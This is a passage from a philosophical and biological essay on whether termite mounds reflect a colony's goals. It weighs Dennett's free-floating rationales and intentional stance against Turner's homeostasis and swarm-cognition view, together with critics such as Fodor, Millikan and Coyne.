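There seem to be reasons for the mound's shape, though that seems odd if nobody understood the mound. In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, Dennett (1983) approached this problem through ground-nesting birds. When a predator comes near the nest, the parent flutters away as if it had a broken wing, and the predator follows it instead of finding the chicks.

Dennett wrote that if the bird meant to deceive, it would have to know that the predator was likely to find the chicks, that the predator also wanted to eat the parent, that the predator would give chase only if it expected to succeed, and that an injured bird looks easy to catch. He thought it very unlikely that any bird reasons like this. He found it more realistic that the bird sees a predator and feels a sudden urge to do a silly dance.

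The reasoning still explains why the dance exists, since parents that did it lost fewer chicks. Dennett asked who had recognised the reasoning if the bird hadn't, and answered: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains why a trait exists although no creature has ever represented it.

Dennett's 2009 paper compares a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva spins to catch food in running water. The two have similar designs, and there are similar reasons for their features. Trap-makers have mostly understood these reasons, and someone wrote them down in a patent application, but no caddis larva has ever known the reasons for its sieve. Dennett grants that some features of the trap may also have come from blind trial and error.

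Termite behavior would have free-floating rationales of the same kind. If the damp-air account is right, closing a tunnel on a windy day saves the colony water. That is a good reason to close it, but each worker responds only to the dry air in front of it.

### Is "reason" a metaphor?

In 1866 Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, wrote to Darwin that the term made people imagine nature choosing, when nature mostly just exterminates the least favourable variations. Darwin admitted that the term was in some respects a bad one but expected readers to get used to it, though Wasserman thinks they never did.

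The term "free-floating rationale" is open to the same complaint. Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, agrees with nearly everything Dennett says about the bird, but calls the term a reification, an abstraction treated as if it were a thing. He thinks the rationale is an idea in the minds of people who study birds, and that it corresponds to a pattern in how birds, chicks and predators interact, with no need for a reason existing in the world as well. Dennett had replied to this sort of worry before, saying that asteroids had centres of gravity before any physicist thought of the idea, and that there is nothing ghostly about that.

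The same explanation can be given without the term: "Parents that did the dance lost fewer chicks because predators followed the parents, and their offspring inherited the dance." This sentence describes only causes, not reasons, and it leaves out nothing the biologist knew. So Benzon is right that the term is dispensable, but Dennett is also right, because the sentence would have been true even if no biologist had ever existed.

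Talk of reasons can still be useful if it helps people make predictions. Dennett wrote that in a region where the only predators are bats, we shouldn't expect moths to have eye spots on their wings, because visual tricks are wasted on an animal that hardly uses its eyes. The blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) gives a similar example. Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because they respond to oleic acid, which decaying ants give off. If dead ants gave off a different chemical, according to the post, ants would probably have evolved to respond to that one. A commenter doubted this, saying that the ants might have evolved a different strategy, and that such talk explains well but predicts poorly. The commenter has a point about the ants, since nobody can rerun their evolution, but the moths are a better case because biologists can check their wings for eye spots.

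Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, thinks Dennett borrows more from psychology than he needs when he treats natural selection as "Mother Nature". We need both beliefs and desires to explain what a person does, because people often fail to get what they want when they are wrong about the facts. But "Mother Nature's beliefs" explain nothing, since she simply does what she "desires". Von Bülow would replace this comparison between natural selection and a person with a simpler way of looking at selection processes.

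None of these criticisms undermines the argument about termites, because it depends only on the claim that nobody represented the reasons for the mound, and the critics accept that claim.

### Fodor and the missing mind

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who argued with Dennett for decades, made a more radical objection in essays from 2007 and 2008. He accepted that species descend from earlier species, but denied that natural selection explains their features.

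Fodor's reasoning concerns traits that always occur together. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and every ancestor that had a pumping heart had a thumping one. Biologists say selection favoured hearts for pumping rather than thumping, and Fodor asked what could make this true. An animal breeder can choose dogs for speed rather than for the long legs that come with it, because the breeder has speed in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor concluded that it can't favour one of two linked traits over the other, and that Darwin was misled by comparing it to breeding.

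*Fodor's Folly*, a reply to the first essay, says the comparison has held up and that Fodor is the one who is misled. Darwin's own account of breeding also counts against Fodor. According to Wasserman, Darwin thought the first person to keep a pigeon with a slightly larger tail had no idea that its descendants would become fantails. Much of the breeders' success came from keeping their best animals without a long-term goal, so even here the breeder's mind contributes less than Fodor supposed.

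The better reply is about causes. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a child's toy in which balls of several sizes fall through holes that get smaller from one level to the next. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. They get there because of their size, since a small red ball would also fall through and a large green one would not. So even in a toy with no mind, there is a fact about which property matters.

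The same goes for hearts. An animal would live if its heart pumped silently but die if its heart thumped without pumping. Facchini and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to termites by looking for a place where evaporation and curvature did not coincide, which they found at the edge of the clay disk.

Some pairs of traits may always occur together, even in experiments. Dennett concedes that in those cases there may be no fact about which trait selection favoured. Fodor would have thought this a serious drawback, particularly because Dennett says the same about some questions of what a person's thoughts mean.

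Fodor said that nobody knows how adaptations arose, and he denied that this supports intelligent design. If he were right, the mound's good fit would be unexplained, but that would not help Paley's case for a planner. Dennett's argument would lose a step, however, because he claims to know a way in which a mound like this can arise without a plan.

### The mound and the Sagrada Família

Dennett used to show audiences two photographs, one of a termite mound and one of the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Both have clusters of tapering towers, and they look remarkably alike. According to an interview about his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind*, the church had a boss who thought it out in advance, and the mound did not. Dennett wanted to know how evolution got from the termites' way of building to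 Gaudí's.

The resemblance counts directly against Paley's inference. If we judged from the photographs alone, we would have to draw the same conclusion about both, and it would be wrong for one of them.

The church and the mound still differ in one important way, because the church's builders had a record of its design. Gaudí died in 1926 with most of the church unbuilt, and the people who continued it had what survived of his drawings and models. Many of the masons probably understood only as much of the whole as their own part required. A mound can also outlast the colony that began it, but its next residents inherit only the soil.

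In other respects Dennett made the two sound more different than they are. Gaudí worked out some of his arches by hanging weighted strings from a ceiling and turning the resulting curves upside down, so gravity helped determine their shape. Wasserman goes further and argues that trial and selection explain human inventions generally, without any need for foresight. A study of 470 violins he cites found that the sound holes changed over several centuries from the round openings of medieval fiddles to the long f-shape that makes the instrument louder. The researchers suggested that makers copied imperfectly and that the louder instruments were selected. The Post-it note also came about by accident. Its makers spent 12 years on it, starting with a weak glue that seemed useless, and didn't know what they would end up making.

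These cases are good evidence that people, like termites, can produce things that work better than anyone intended, but poor evidence that nobody ever plans. Violins would also have changed gradually if their makers had listened carefully and altered one thing at a time. Someone who draws a tower before building it has a description of the finished tower to compare the work with, no matter how many accidents shaped the drawing.

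### The argument in steps

Dennett never set the termite case out as a formal argument, but it can be put like this.

1. A termite mound suits its inhabitants well. It keeps the nest damp and its temperature steady, and it lets gas out through a wall that keeps most predators out.
2. No termite has the finished mound in mind or understands why it works. Workers respond to what they meet on the spot, and the queen gives no orders.
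3. Natural selection can produce workers whose responses add up to such a mound, because colonies with better mounds found more colonies.
4. Natural selection has no mind, so it does not have the mound in mind either.
5. Therefore a result can suit its use well although nobody ever had that result as a goal.
6. Therefore a good fit does not by itself prove that the result was somebody's goal.

The second step rests partly on the fact that nobody has found a plan in a termite. Experiments show that workers can build a good deal without one, but those experiments covered only small groups over hours or days. The third step relies on a general theory that has very strong support. The evidence for mounds in particular is thinner, because none of the building experiments measured whether colonies with different responses differed in how many new colonies they founded.

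Someone who shares Paley's faith may reply that God could have guided natural selection, and the argument doesn't rule this out. According to Philosophy News, Dennett only has to show that a mindless process is sufficient, and then a mind is not necessary. The argument also allows for the many well-fitted things that do come from somebody's goal, including every telescope, so a person who finds a well-fitted thing needs to look at how it came about.

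The argument also doesn't depend on termites. Even if workers turned out to have a detailed mental picture of the mound, the caddis fly's sieve and the moth's eye spots would still be counterexamples to Paley.

### Why the colony might still have a goal

Even though no termite has the mound as a goal, the colony might. A whole can have a goal that none of its parts has, and Dennett's own work contains the best example.

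Dennett pointed out in the interview that Gaudí planned the church with a brain that, like anyone's, had about 86 billion neurons, "each more clueless than a termite, with no boss". None of those cells wanted to build a church or knew what a church was, though Gaudí did. If ignorant parts could never make up something with a goal, nobody would have goals, and Paley's telescope wouldn't have had a designer.

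Dennett had been saying this for years. In notes on his 2009 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, *Termites and Towers* reports him saying that living things are made of parts that are not alive, and that comprehension can likewise come from parts that don't comprehend. He added that our brains are more like termite castles than like Turing's computers.

The comparison doesn't show that a colony has goals, since a heap of sand also consists of parts without goals. The way the parts fit together matters, and Dennett thought brains and colonies differ greatly in this. Most people, he said, think it isn't like anything to be a termite colony, yet a human brain is also a crowd of semi-independent cells. According to *Daniel C. Dennett* (Downes, 2014), he explained the difference by saying that human brains evolved together with culture, and he compared bringing up a child to installing thousands of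 apps on the brain. Language matters most, because people can use it to describe something that doesn't exist yet and then discuss how to make it.

As far as anyone knows, termites have nothing like this. But that is a claim about colonies, so it needs evidence about colonies. Showing that single workers don't understand what they are building isn't enough, because single neurons don't understand anything either. Wasserman complains that Dennett has exchanged one puzzle for another, because he now has to explain how 86 billion cells that understand nothing organise themselves into a planner. This describes Dennett's position fairly, and he said himself that it was the puzzle.

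### Whether understanding comes in degrees

Dennett thinks understanding comes in degrees, which is his answer to philosophers who object that no arrangement of mindless parts will ever amount to a mind. A computer's processor doesn't really understand addition, he writes in the 2012 article, but it reliably adds when told to, so it "sorta" understands. A chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" sorta understands what she is saying, and Dennett said he sorta understood E = mc². He thinks there is no line above which true understanding begins, just as there was no first mammal.

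In the 2017 book, he sorts creatures into four grades. The simplest are born with fixed responses. Others can also learn from reward and punishment, and still others can try out an action in their heads before risking it. Humans, in the top grade, use thinking tools inherited from others, such as words, numbers and diagrams. The building experiments give no reason to place a termite worker above the lowest grade, though they weren't designed to test for learning.

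If understanding comes in degrees, "competence without comprehension" is too simple. Dennett partly admits this when he writes that as competence grows, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it involves no comprehension. A critic could therefore say that termites understand mounds a little, which would threaten the second step of the argument.

One way to test whether an animal understands the purpose of a rule it follows is to look for cases where following the rule no longer serves that purpose. The American biologist E. O. Wilson dabbed oleic acid on live ants, and their nestmates carried them, struggling, to the refuse pile. The nestmates were following a rule about a smell and had no grasp of death or hygiene. The wasp that built a second funnel on top of its first did much the same. A termite worker that drops its pellet where the air turns dry may sorta understand where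 the damp air ends. But that is far from understanding ventilation, even a little, and the argument requires only that workers not understand the mound.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a different objection when he reviewed the 2017 book in the New York Review of Books. Dennett holds that conscious experience is a kind of user-illusion, like the icons on a computer screen, which let people use the machine without knowing what happens inside it. Nagel replied that how things seem to us is what needs explaining. If I seem to be in pain, I am already having an experience, and calling it an illusion doesn't remove it. He thought Dennett was denying something obvious because it did not fit Dennett's picture of science.

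Nagel's objection is serious, but it concerns experience, and the termite argument is about understanding. Understanding a building largely means being able to explain why it stands up, predict what would make it fall, or fix a fault nobody has seen before. Someone can believe that these abilities could arise from mindless parts and still agree with Nagel that this would not explain what pain feels like. Dennett would have rejected this division between understanding and experience, because he thought experience had no extra ingredient left to explain. If he was wrong, his larger claim that all minds come from uncomprehending parts is in doubt, but the mound is still as good a counterexample to Paley.

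### Treating a colony as if it wanted something

Dennett also had a theory of what it is to have a goal. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's make-up. From the design stance, we assume it will work as it is supposed to, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent.

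*Habits*, a paper on personal identity, lists the steps in Dennett's method for predicting what a thing will do. We decide to treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett applied this method to dogs and chess computers as well as people.

It also works on a thermostat. The thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20°C and "believes" that it is at 17°C, so it will turn on the heating. It works on a termite colony too. If we suppose that the colony wants to keep its nest damp and its enemies out, we would expect it to notice a hole cut in the mound and close it, as the colony that Zachariah and colleagues filmed did. We can predict this without knowing anything about pellets, antennae or evaporation.

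For Dennett, being predictable from the intentional stance, that is, by treating a thing as having beliefs and aims, is nearly all there is to having aims. In a passage quoted in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that only someone who adopts this stance can discern. On this view, there is a real pattern in what colonies do, and a person who refuses to use the stance may miss it. This is compatible with his claim that nobody understands the mound, because a colony can be predictable in this way without anyone, or any part of it, representing the aim.

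Dennett himself considered the objection that the stance is far too easy to apply, using the example of a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He answered that the lectern's beliefs add nothing, since we could already predict its behaviour without them, whereas we would find it very hard to predict a chess player at all without the stance.

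A colony is somewhere between the two. The stance predicted the repair, but it can also fail. The air in an Indian nest grows stale by day, so we would expect a colony that wanted fresh air to leave an extra hole open. Yet the termites sealed even the narrow holes that King and colleagues drilled. We can fix the prediction by adding that the colony cares more about keeping out enemies or dry air. But if we add a new desire after every failure, we are no longer predicting anything, so a desire is worth attributing only if it also helps us predict cases we haven't seen yet.

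*Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* finds the theory circular. If beliefs and desires are whatever we find by adopting the intentional stance, we can't explain the stance as looking for beliefs and desires. Explaining what a belief is requires an independent account of the stance. This is a gap in the theory of belief, but it is less of a problem for predicting what colonies do, since we can use the stance without being able to define it.

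### Borrowed aims

Many people will feel that a thermostat's aim isn't its own. It aims at 20°C because somebody set the dial. Fodor and the American philosopher John Searle held that all machines are like this, and that only minds have aims and meanings that don't come from someone else.

Dennett replies with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to be frozen and build a robot to protect your capsule until 2401. Because you can't steer it while you are asleep, the robot has to find its own energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and form plans you never thought of, some of which may even be bad for you. According to Fodor and Searle, it still has only borrowed aims, because you built it for your own purposes. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe animals, including us, as survival machines that evolved because they preserved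 their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's aims are borrowed, so are ours, and that being borrowed therefore doesn't make an aim unreal.

The story is a good reply to the claim that no artefact could have aims of its own, but a weaker account of where our aims come from. You had a purpose when you built the robot, but genes and natural selection have none, as Dennett insists, so we can't have got our aims from theirs. A defender of Fodor could say that this is why our aims are original and the robot's aren't. Dennett answers that "original" then means only that no planner appears in the history behind an aim, which is also true of a termite colony.

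Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher who also based her account of meaning on natural selection, thought Dennett left too much to the observer. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she traces their disagreement to his treating the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance. Dennett held that even the purposes of natural traits depend on interpretation, which leaves interpreters some freedom. Millikan thought a trait's function depends on what it did in the past that helped it spread, however people now find it useful to describe the trait. On her view, if the mound's wall spread because it kept out enemies, it would be a historical fact that keeping out enemies is its function.

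Neither view requires the colony to have a picture of its mound. For Dennett, we can say the colony wants a damp nest as long as saying so helps us predict its behavior, and others have since applied the same stance to AI systems. Turner, who believes the colony has purposes of its own, thinks Dennett's approach leaves out what is most interesting about termites.

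## Turner's view: the colony has purposes of its own

For a long time J. Scott Turner thought of termites as little robots that followed simple algorithms. He changed his mind after years of watching them in a dark room on a Namibian farm, and came to think that termites want things, both individually and as a colony. He reached this view through physiology, and most of his evidence concerns how colonies keep their nests supplied with air and water. He accepts that workers follow local cues, but doubts that these alone can explain why the mound, the termites and the fungus fit together so well.

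### An organ outside the body

In *The Extended Organism* (2000), Turner argued that a structure an animal builds can be part of its physiology. Richard Dawkins had already pointed out that an animal's genes have effects beyond its body, as when a spider spins a web. Turner added that such structures can do the work of organs. A *Macrotermes* nest uses about as much oxygen as a goat, and the fungus accounts for most of it. The mound supplies this oxygen to the colony, as lungs do for a goat.

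Turner thought that wind drove this lung. Later evidence points to the daily temperature cycle, but the comparison still holds because it doesn't depend on what moves the air.

A cave also shelters and ventilates whatever lives in it, but it isn't considered an organ. For Turner, the mound is different because termites constantly renew it. Wind and rain can strip several hundred kilograms of soil from it in a year, and workers carry up enough to replace the loss. He therefore describes the mound as a process, a balance between erosion and rebuilding.

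Other termites also keep rebuilding their nests. For *The Nest Growth of the Neotropical Mound-Building Termite, Cornitermes cumulans*, Cosarinsky (2011) cut slices 0.03 millimetres thick from the walls of a small, a medium and a large nest in Argentina. The underground walls of the small nest were piles of lens-shaped pellets, each in a thin organic coat. In the large nest the pellets were gone, and the floor was dense cemented sand with only about 2% pore space, compared with 10 to 20% in the smaller nests. The termites had evidently taken the early walls apart and reused the soil. The sample was only three nests, but this rebuilding resembles the way a body remodels its bones.

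### Steady like an elephant

Turner defines homeostasis more strictly than most people do. He calls a system homeostatic only if it does work to hold itself away from the state it would otherwise drift into. The middle of a very large rock and the inside of an elephant both stay at a steady temperature, but only the elephant is homeostatic in this sense. The rock's temperature is steady because the rock warms and cools slowly, while the elephant produces heat as fast as it loses it and adjusts its heat production when the weather changes.

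By that test, the steady temperature of a termite nest doesn't count, since the mass of soil accounts for it. Turner's best example is oxygen. Let M be the litres of oxygen that a colony uses in a day, F the litres of fresh air that reach the nest, and x the fraction of that air's volume by which its oxygen falls. Then

x = M/F.

A large colony has a larger M than a small one. Turner compared nests under mounds of three sizes and found about the same oxygen level in all of them. If x is the same, F must increase in proportion to M, so the larger mounds were moving more air. Turner explains that bigger colonies build taller mounds, which reach into faster wind.

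He takes this match as a sign of regulation, but it could have a simpler cause. A colony with twice as many termites needs more air, but it also has twice as many builders. If a bigger workforce always builds a bigger mound, F will rise with M even if no termite responds to stale air. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing a colony's demand for oxygen without changing the number of workers, perhaps by removing part of its fungus.

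Water is a clearer case. In dry periods, workers carry water into the nest from deeper soil, and after heavy rain they carry wet soil up to the surface, where it dries. The colony reverses its work when conditions change, as an elephant shivers when cold and flaps its ears when hot.

### Design that comes from keeping steady

Biologists usually explain homeostasis as a product of natural selection. In *The Tinkerer's Accomplice* (2007), Turner treated it more as a cause. He argued that living things constantly work to make their surroundings steady, and that this work produces well-fitted structures.

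Turner thinks a mound comes to fit its colony in much the way a bone comes to fit its load. Bone cells add material where the load is heavy and remove it where the load is light, so a tennis player's racket arm grows thicker bones than the other arm. No gene contains a description of that arm. Its bones fit their load because the cells respond to strain throughout the player's life. In a mound, termites play the role of the bone cells.

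He credits the idea to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, a contemporary of Darwin. The word "homeostasis" came later, from the American physiologist Walter Cannon. In *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour*, Turner and the architecture scholar Alan Penn say that modern biologists treat homeostasis as the outcome of a mechanism, while Bernard treated the mechanism as the outcome of homeostasis. Bechtel and Bich, in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, share part of this complaint, arguing that the cyberneticists, who studied feedback in machines and animals, eclipsed a broader idea of homeostasis. Goldstein (2019), in *How does homeostasis happen?*, asks whether homeostasis is a goal that drives the body's processes, as Turner holds, or a fact that emerges from them.

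### From the first alarm to the finished repair

Turner thinks the colony's purposes are easiest to see when someone damages its mound. In The Conversation, he describes drilling a hole in the side of one. After about ten minutes a few termites arrive and start building a mud wall, and more join them until the hole is sealed. He asks how blind insects that live far below find the hole, and how they know when to stop.

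His own account of the repair largely answers both questions. He describes three stages. First, the hole lets gusts into a mound where the air is normally still, and the disturbance reaches the nest and rouses the workers. According to National Geographic, the workers fill their mouths with soil and head for the damage, and the commotion draws in others. This stage lasts about an hour, long enough to patch a small hole.

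In the second stage, the workers build pillars and sheets that merge into a spongy mass. Turner, like Grassé, explains this by a scent in the soil that prompts workers to add more soil. They build throughout the mound, but most near the hole, because the gusts are strongest there. Building ends when the air is calm again and the scent has faded.

The third stage takes weeks. Termites seem to dislike abrupt edges, and the second stage leaves many. Workers that find one take it apart and carry the soil outwards, eventually to the surface, until the inside of the mound is smooth again. They do almost none of this in the dry season, when they avoid the parched upper mound, and resume when the rains make it habitable.

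A worker can find the hole by following the disturbed air, and it stops building when the disturbance stops. Workers also build deep inside the mound, far from any damage, and the colony then takes weeks to remove the result. This is what we would expect if each worker responds to a draught, and it would be odd if the colony knew where the hole was.

The result of a more drastic experiment is harder to explain. Turner and his colleagues scraped away an entire mound with a front-end loader and left the underground nest intact. Within 90 days the colony had rebuilt the mound in its former shape, including a spire that pointed towards the sun's average position overhead. This resembled a salamander regrowing a lost leg. Alfred Emerson had already called nest repair a form of regeneration in 1956, and linked it to homeostasis in the colony as a whole.

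A mound may regrow to the same shape because the colony, the soil, the nest and the path of the sun have not changed, even though the regrowth looks like the work of memory. In Ocko and colleagues' model, in which workers respond to odour, the mound's shape depends on conditions like these, so a colony that lost its mound would build a similar one again. Researchers could test for memory by changing the conditions, for example by shading one side of the site, and seeing whether the old shape still came back.

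### Tunnels that open with the rains

The mound of *M. michaelseni* has an outer layer that changes with the seasons. Turner calls it the egress complex, a dense lattice of tunnels three to five millimetres wide at the surface that joins the large passages inside to the open air. It appears mainly on the north side, which faces the midday sun in Namibia, and mainly in the rainy season. Dijkstra (2023), in *Termite mounds reveal secret to creating ‘living and breathing’ buildings*, reports that workers keep the tunnels blocked for the rest of the year.

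A colony that opens its walls when it is wet and busy and closes them when it is dry seems to be managing its air and water. Andréen and Soar (2023), in *Termite-inspired metamaterials for flow-active building envelopes*, tested how moving the air in the tunnels affects gas exchange. They scanned a piece of a spire four centimetres thick, printed a nylon copy, and set it between two chambers, one holding air with extra carbon dioxide. A loudspeaker pushed the air in the tunnels back and forth by about five millimetres, far too little to carry it straight through. Even so, at around 40 movements a second, gas crossed the copy about five times as fast as in still air. Doubling the length of the movement raised this to about 15 times.

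Flat models filled with water and dye showed why. In branching tunnels, the water broke up into eddies that mixed the dye from one side to the other. In straight tunnels, it mostly flowed out and back.

This is good evidence that the lattice could help a mound exchange gas in a light, gusty wind. But the effect was negligible below ten movements a second, and most of the energy in natural gusts is in slower changes. The copy also contained no termites, and the experiments did not measure tunnels opening or closing. Andréen and Soar write that the function of the egress complex is undetermined, but suggest that it may exchange respiratory gases or spread moisture during building.

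Termites could also open and close the tunnels for a simpler reason. Workers use the tunnels to carry soil to the surface, mostly in the rains. If they extend a tunnel in damp air and close it in dry air, as in the damp-air account, the whole mound would open in the wet season and close in the dry season without any worker knowing the season.

### A colony that senses, remembers and errs

Turner's summary of a 2007 workshop talk, reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Swarm cognition* (2009), describes the mound system as "a cognitive system that has knowledge of its world" and can turn that knowledge into structure. In 2011 he developed this into a theory of swarm cognition, in which the termites think partly by means of their mound, much as a person does a long sum on paper. He argues that the mound's structure serves as a kind of map of its own condition and guides the swarm to where repairs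 are needed.

This is a reasonable way to describe memory in a colony. Turner says a worker lives about six weeks, and some repairs take longer than that, so the workers that finish a job may never have met those that began it. The unfinished work carries over from one group to the next. Every account of building in which workers respond to earlier deposits includes this kind of memory, and nobody in the dispute denies it.

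Turner also makes the more unusual claim that a colony can make errors. He has found that altering a swarm's surroundings can make it behave strangely. Sometimes the termites cluster tightly and ignore what is going on around them, which he compares to aphasia, the loss of speech or understanding after brain damage. If a colony can err, there must be a standard it has failed to meet, so it must be trying to do something.

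But an observer can easily misread what animals are doing. In Nautilus' *The Termite and the Architect* (2013), the entomologist John Wenzel recalls watching paper wasps build nests of six-sided cells. Now and then a worker made a cell with five sides, and others tore it out. When Wenzel called these cells errors, his professor, Rudolf Jander, asked him, "Are you in the mind of the wasp?" Wenzel took more measurements and found that the five-sided cells were in places where the nest would later curve, and that they strengthened it. The clustered termites may be confused, or they may be doing something that Turner hasn't recognised. Their usual responses may also simply achieve nothing in a laboratory dish.

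Other researchers also describe insect groups as cognitive, but more cautiously. Trianni, Tuci and colleagues (2011), in the same journal issue as Turner, say only that an insect swarm "appears to exhibit cognitive behaviour" because of the insects' interactions with each other and their environment. The disagreement is partly about what "cognition" means. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, cognition in the traditional sense involves forming and using representations, and many people assume that it needs a nervous system. Researchers who speak of "minimal cognition" extend the idea to slime moulds, plants and bacteria. A termite colony easily qualifies in this broader sense, but to show that it is cognitive in the traditional sense, someone would have to find its representations.

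### What Turner adds to the local rules

Turner thinks local rules explain a good deal, but not everything. Many kinds of termites build by stigmergy, but only a few of the fungus growers build anything like the *Macrotermes* mound, so he argues that stigmergy can't explain the difference. He believes the difference comes from homeostasis, combined with a fungus that uses so much oxygen that the termites have to work hard to keep up.

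Some colonies start a small extra fungus garden away from the main nest, and a small extra mound always rises with it. Turner interprets this as the colony providing a new organ for a new demand. Ocko and colleagues' model could also explain the extra mound, because a second source of odour would prompt a second patch of building.

The comparison with other termites shows that something besides stigmergy is at work. But Turner has already suggested that it might be a fungus that fouls the air and workers that remodel places they find uncomfortable. The workers' remodeling follows another local rule, so his explanation needs purpose only if he means something more by homeostasis than workers following such rules.

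Turner could mean one of three things. The colony might merely hold some condition steady, as a body holds its temperature. It might represent the condition it is trying to reach. Or it might want that condition, somewhat as a thirsty person wants water. A system could do the first without the second or third.

Turner means all three. His work on oxygen and moisture concerns the first. With Penn, he makes the second claim outright, writing that termites form "a cognitive representation, at both individual and swarm level" of a desirable environment. On this view, they represent still air and steady levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity. Neither he nor Penn says that termites represent the shape of the mound, so his position is compatible with the failure to find a blueprint.

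The same article makes the third claim. Swarms of automata can shape their surroundings, Penn and Turner write, but "cannot properly be said to *want* to shape environments in a particular way". They think machines can imitate parts of cognition, which they call the purpose of artificial intelligence, but can't be cognitive systems as living things are. In The Conversation, Turner describes termites as "living things with individuality, wants and desires", and credits them, individually and collectively, with "something like a soul". Turner (2019) extends the argument to brains in *Homeostasis as a fundamental principle for a coherent theory of brains*, and says the purpose they serve comes from homeostasis.

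### Feedback without a goal

The oldest reply to this kind of argument is that a simple mechanism can hold a condition steady. When someone flushes a toilet, the float in the cistern sinks and opens a valve, and water runs in until the float rises and closes it. The water returns every time to a level set by the length of the float's arm, and the cistern contains no description of that level.

The same can be true of a colony's air. Suppose workers open up passages wherever the air is staler than some threshold s, and block them wherever it is fresher. If a sets how fast they work, the supply of fresh air changes at the rate

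dF/dt = a(M/F − s).

F stops changing when M/F = s, so it settles at M/s. For Lüscher's colony, with s at 2%, the supply settles at 12,000 litres of air a day. If the colony doubles in size, the oxygen shortfall rises to 4%, and workers open passages until the supply reaches 24,000 litres and the shortfall is back to 2%. Colonies of every size end up with the same oxygen level, as in Turner's comparison, though no termite knows how big its colony is. The rule is invented for this example. Nobody has shown that workers respond to oxygen this way, and in Turner's account of repair they respond to disturbed air.

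Something in each worker must correspond to s, and a defender of Turner could call that a represented goal, but it would be a goal about the air around one animal. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* takes a middle position. It holds that any loop pursues a goal if it compares the present state with a set point and acts to reduce the difference, and it places such loops on a scale that runs up to complex thought. On that definition both the colony and the cistern have goals. Turner would accept the first result but not the second, because he denies that a machine can want anything.

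### Selection and the 2017 book

The other main reply concerns where the feedback came from. Turner writes in *Purpose and Desire* (2017) that "Homeostasis does not derive from natural selection; it is homeostasis that drives selection", a passage that Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* quotes and condemns. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne was just as harsh on his blog, Why Evolution Is True (2017). He pointed out that breeders can select animals for more or less constancy in various traits. Constancy therefore varies between individuals in ways that they pass on, and natural selection can act on it. A line of termites whose workers tolerated stale air would have lost out to lines whose workers did not.

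Part of Turner's claim still holds. Selection can only work on things that already last long enough to reproduce, so some ability to persist must have come before selection. But this is a point about the first living things. It gives no reason to think that anything besides selection was needed to shape termite workers' responses to moisture, which came billions of years later.

Turner also argued that biologists' explanation of adaptation is circular, because they define adaptations as products of selection and selection by its adaptations. Coyne replied that biologists test particular claims about what a trait is for. Such claims can fail a test, which they couldn't if the theory were circular. For example, some thought that zebras' stripes hid them from predators or confused the predators, but experiments have since favoured the view that stripes deter biting flies.

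In the book's most notorious passage, Turner asked whether birds fly because "in a deep sense, the ancestors of birds wanted to fly". Coyne replied that, by the same reasoning, bacteria became resistant to antibiotics because they wanted, in a deep sense, to survive them. A commenter on Coyne's blog suggested a milder reading. If some small dinosaurs took to jumping between trees, selection would have favored those that glided best, so their behavior would have helped steer their evolution. Most biologists could accept that, but it requires only that animals behave in certain ways, whereas Turner wrote that their wants had "dragged the genes into the future".

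Coyne noted that the Templeton Foundation had funded the book, that Turner is a Christian and that advocates of intelligent design had endorsed it, but he added that the arguments could be refuted on their own. Turner objected that Coyne had first attacked the book without reading all of it. Coyne then read the rest and didn't change his mind. According to The Christian Century, Turner had insisted that his 2007 book was neither about intelligent design nor a critique of Darwinism. That defense is harder to make for the 2017 book, which says that "a deep intelligence is at work in life". Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and read it more mildly, as a proposal that the strictly materialist approach to life could use some help.

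Turner's general answer is that his critics rule out his conclusion in advance. In a passage that Blackwell's quotes, he complains of a "Hobson's choice" in which a biologist must either dismiss purpose or stop being a scientist. This is a fair worry about some of the reviews, which treat his use of the word "purpose" as enough to discredit him. But *Evolutionary Science, not Darwinism*, a forum post, raises a simpler objection that this doesn't answer: after about 150 pages, the poster had found no real definition of "desire". Without one, it is hard to say what observation would show that a termite or a colony did not want something.

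According to The Conversation, Turner was convinced by watching termites groom each other. One worker licks another and works the other's legs and antennae through its jaws, while the termite being groomed holds still and offers the next limb. Other termites gather to wait their turn. He decided that a robot could never want to be groomed and that these animals did. He may be right about the animals. Whether insects feel anything is an open question, and a few hours at a Petri dish might reasonably sway someone who has watched termites for decades. But the workers in the dish wanted grooming, or perhaps water. Even if all million workers in a colony have wants of that kind, it doesn't follow that the colony wants a ventilated mound.

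## Whether the mound shows a goal or only a result

Turner and Dennett could watch a colony seal a hole in its mound and agree about where every pellet went, but still disagree about what it means to say that the colony wanted the hole closed. Further observation could settle this only if they both accepted some test for having a goal. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several since the 1940s. One defines a goal by feedback, another by persistence and plasticity, a third by natural selection, and a fourth by guidance from outside.

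A colony might aim at a particular shape of mound, at damp air in the nest, or at gas exchange that keeps the nest's air fresh enough. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, agrees with the biologist Ernst Mayr that only activities and processes have goals. We can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what they are trying to achieve. A finished mound is also an object, so the question about its shape is whether the termites' building aims at that shape.

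### Correcting an error

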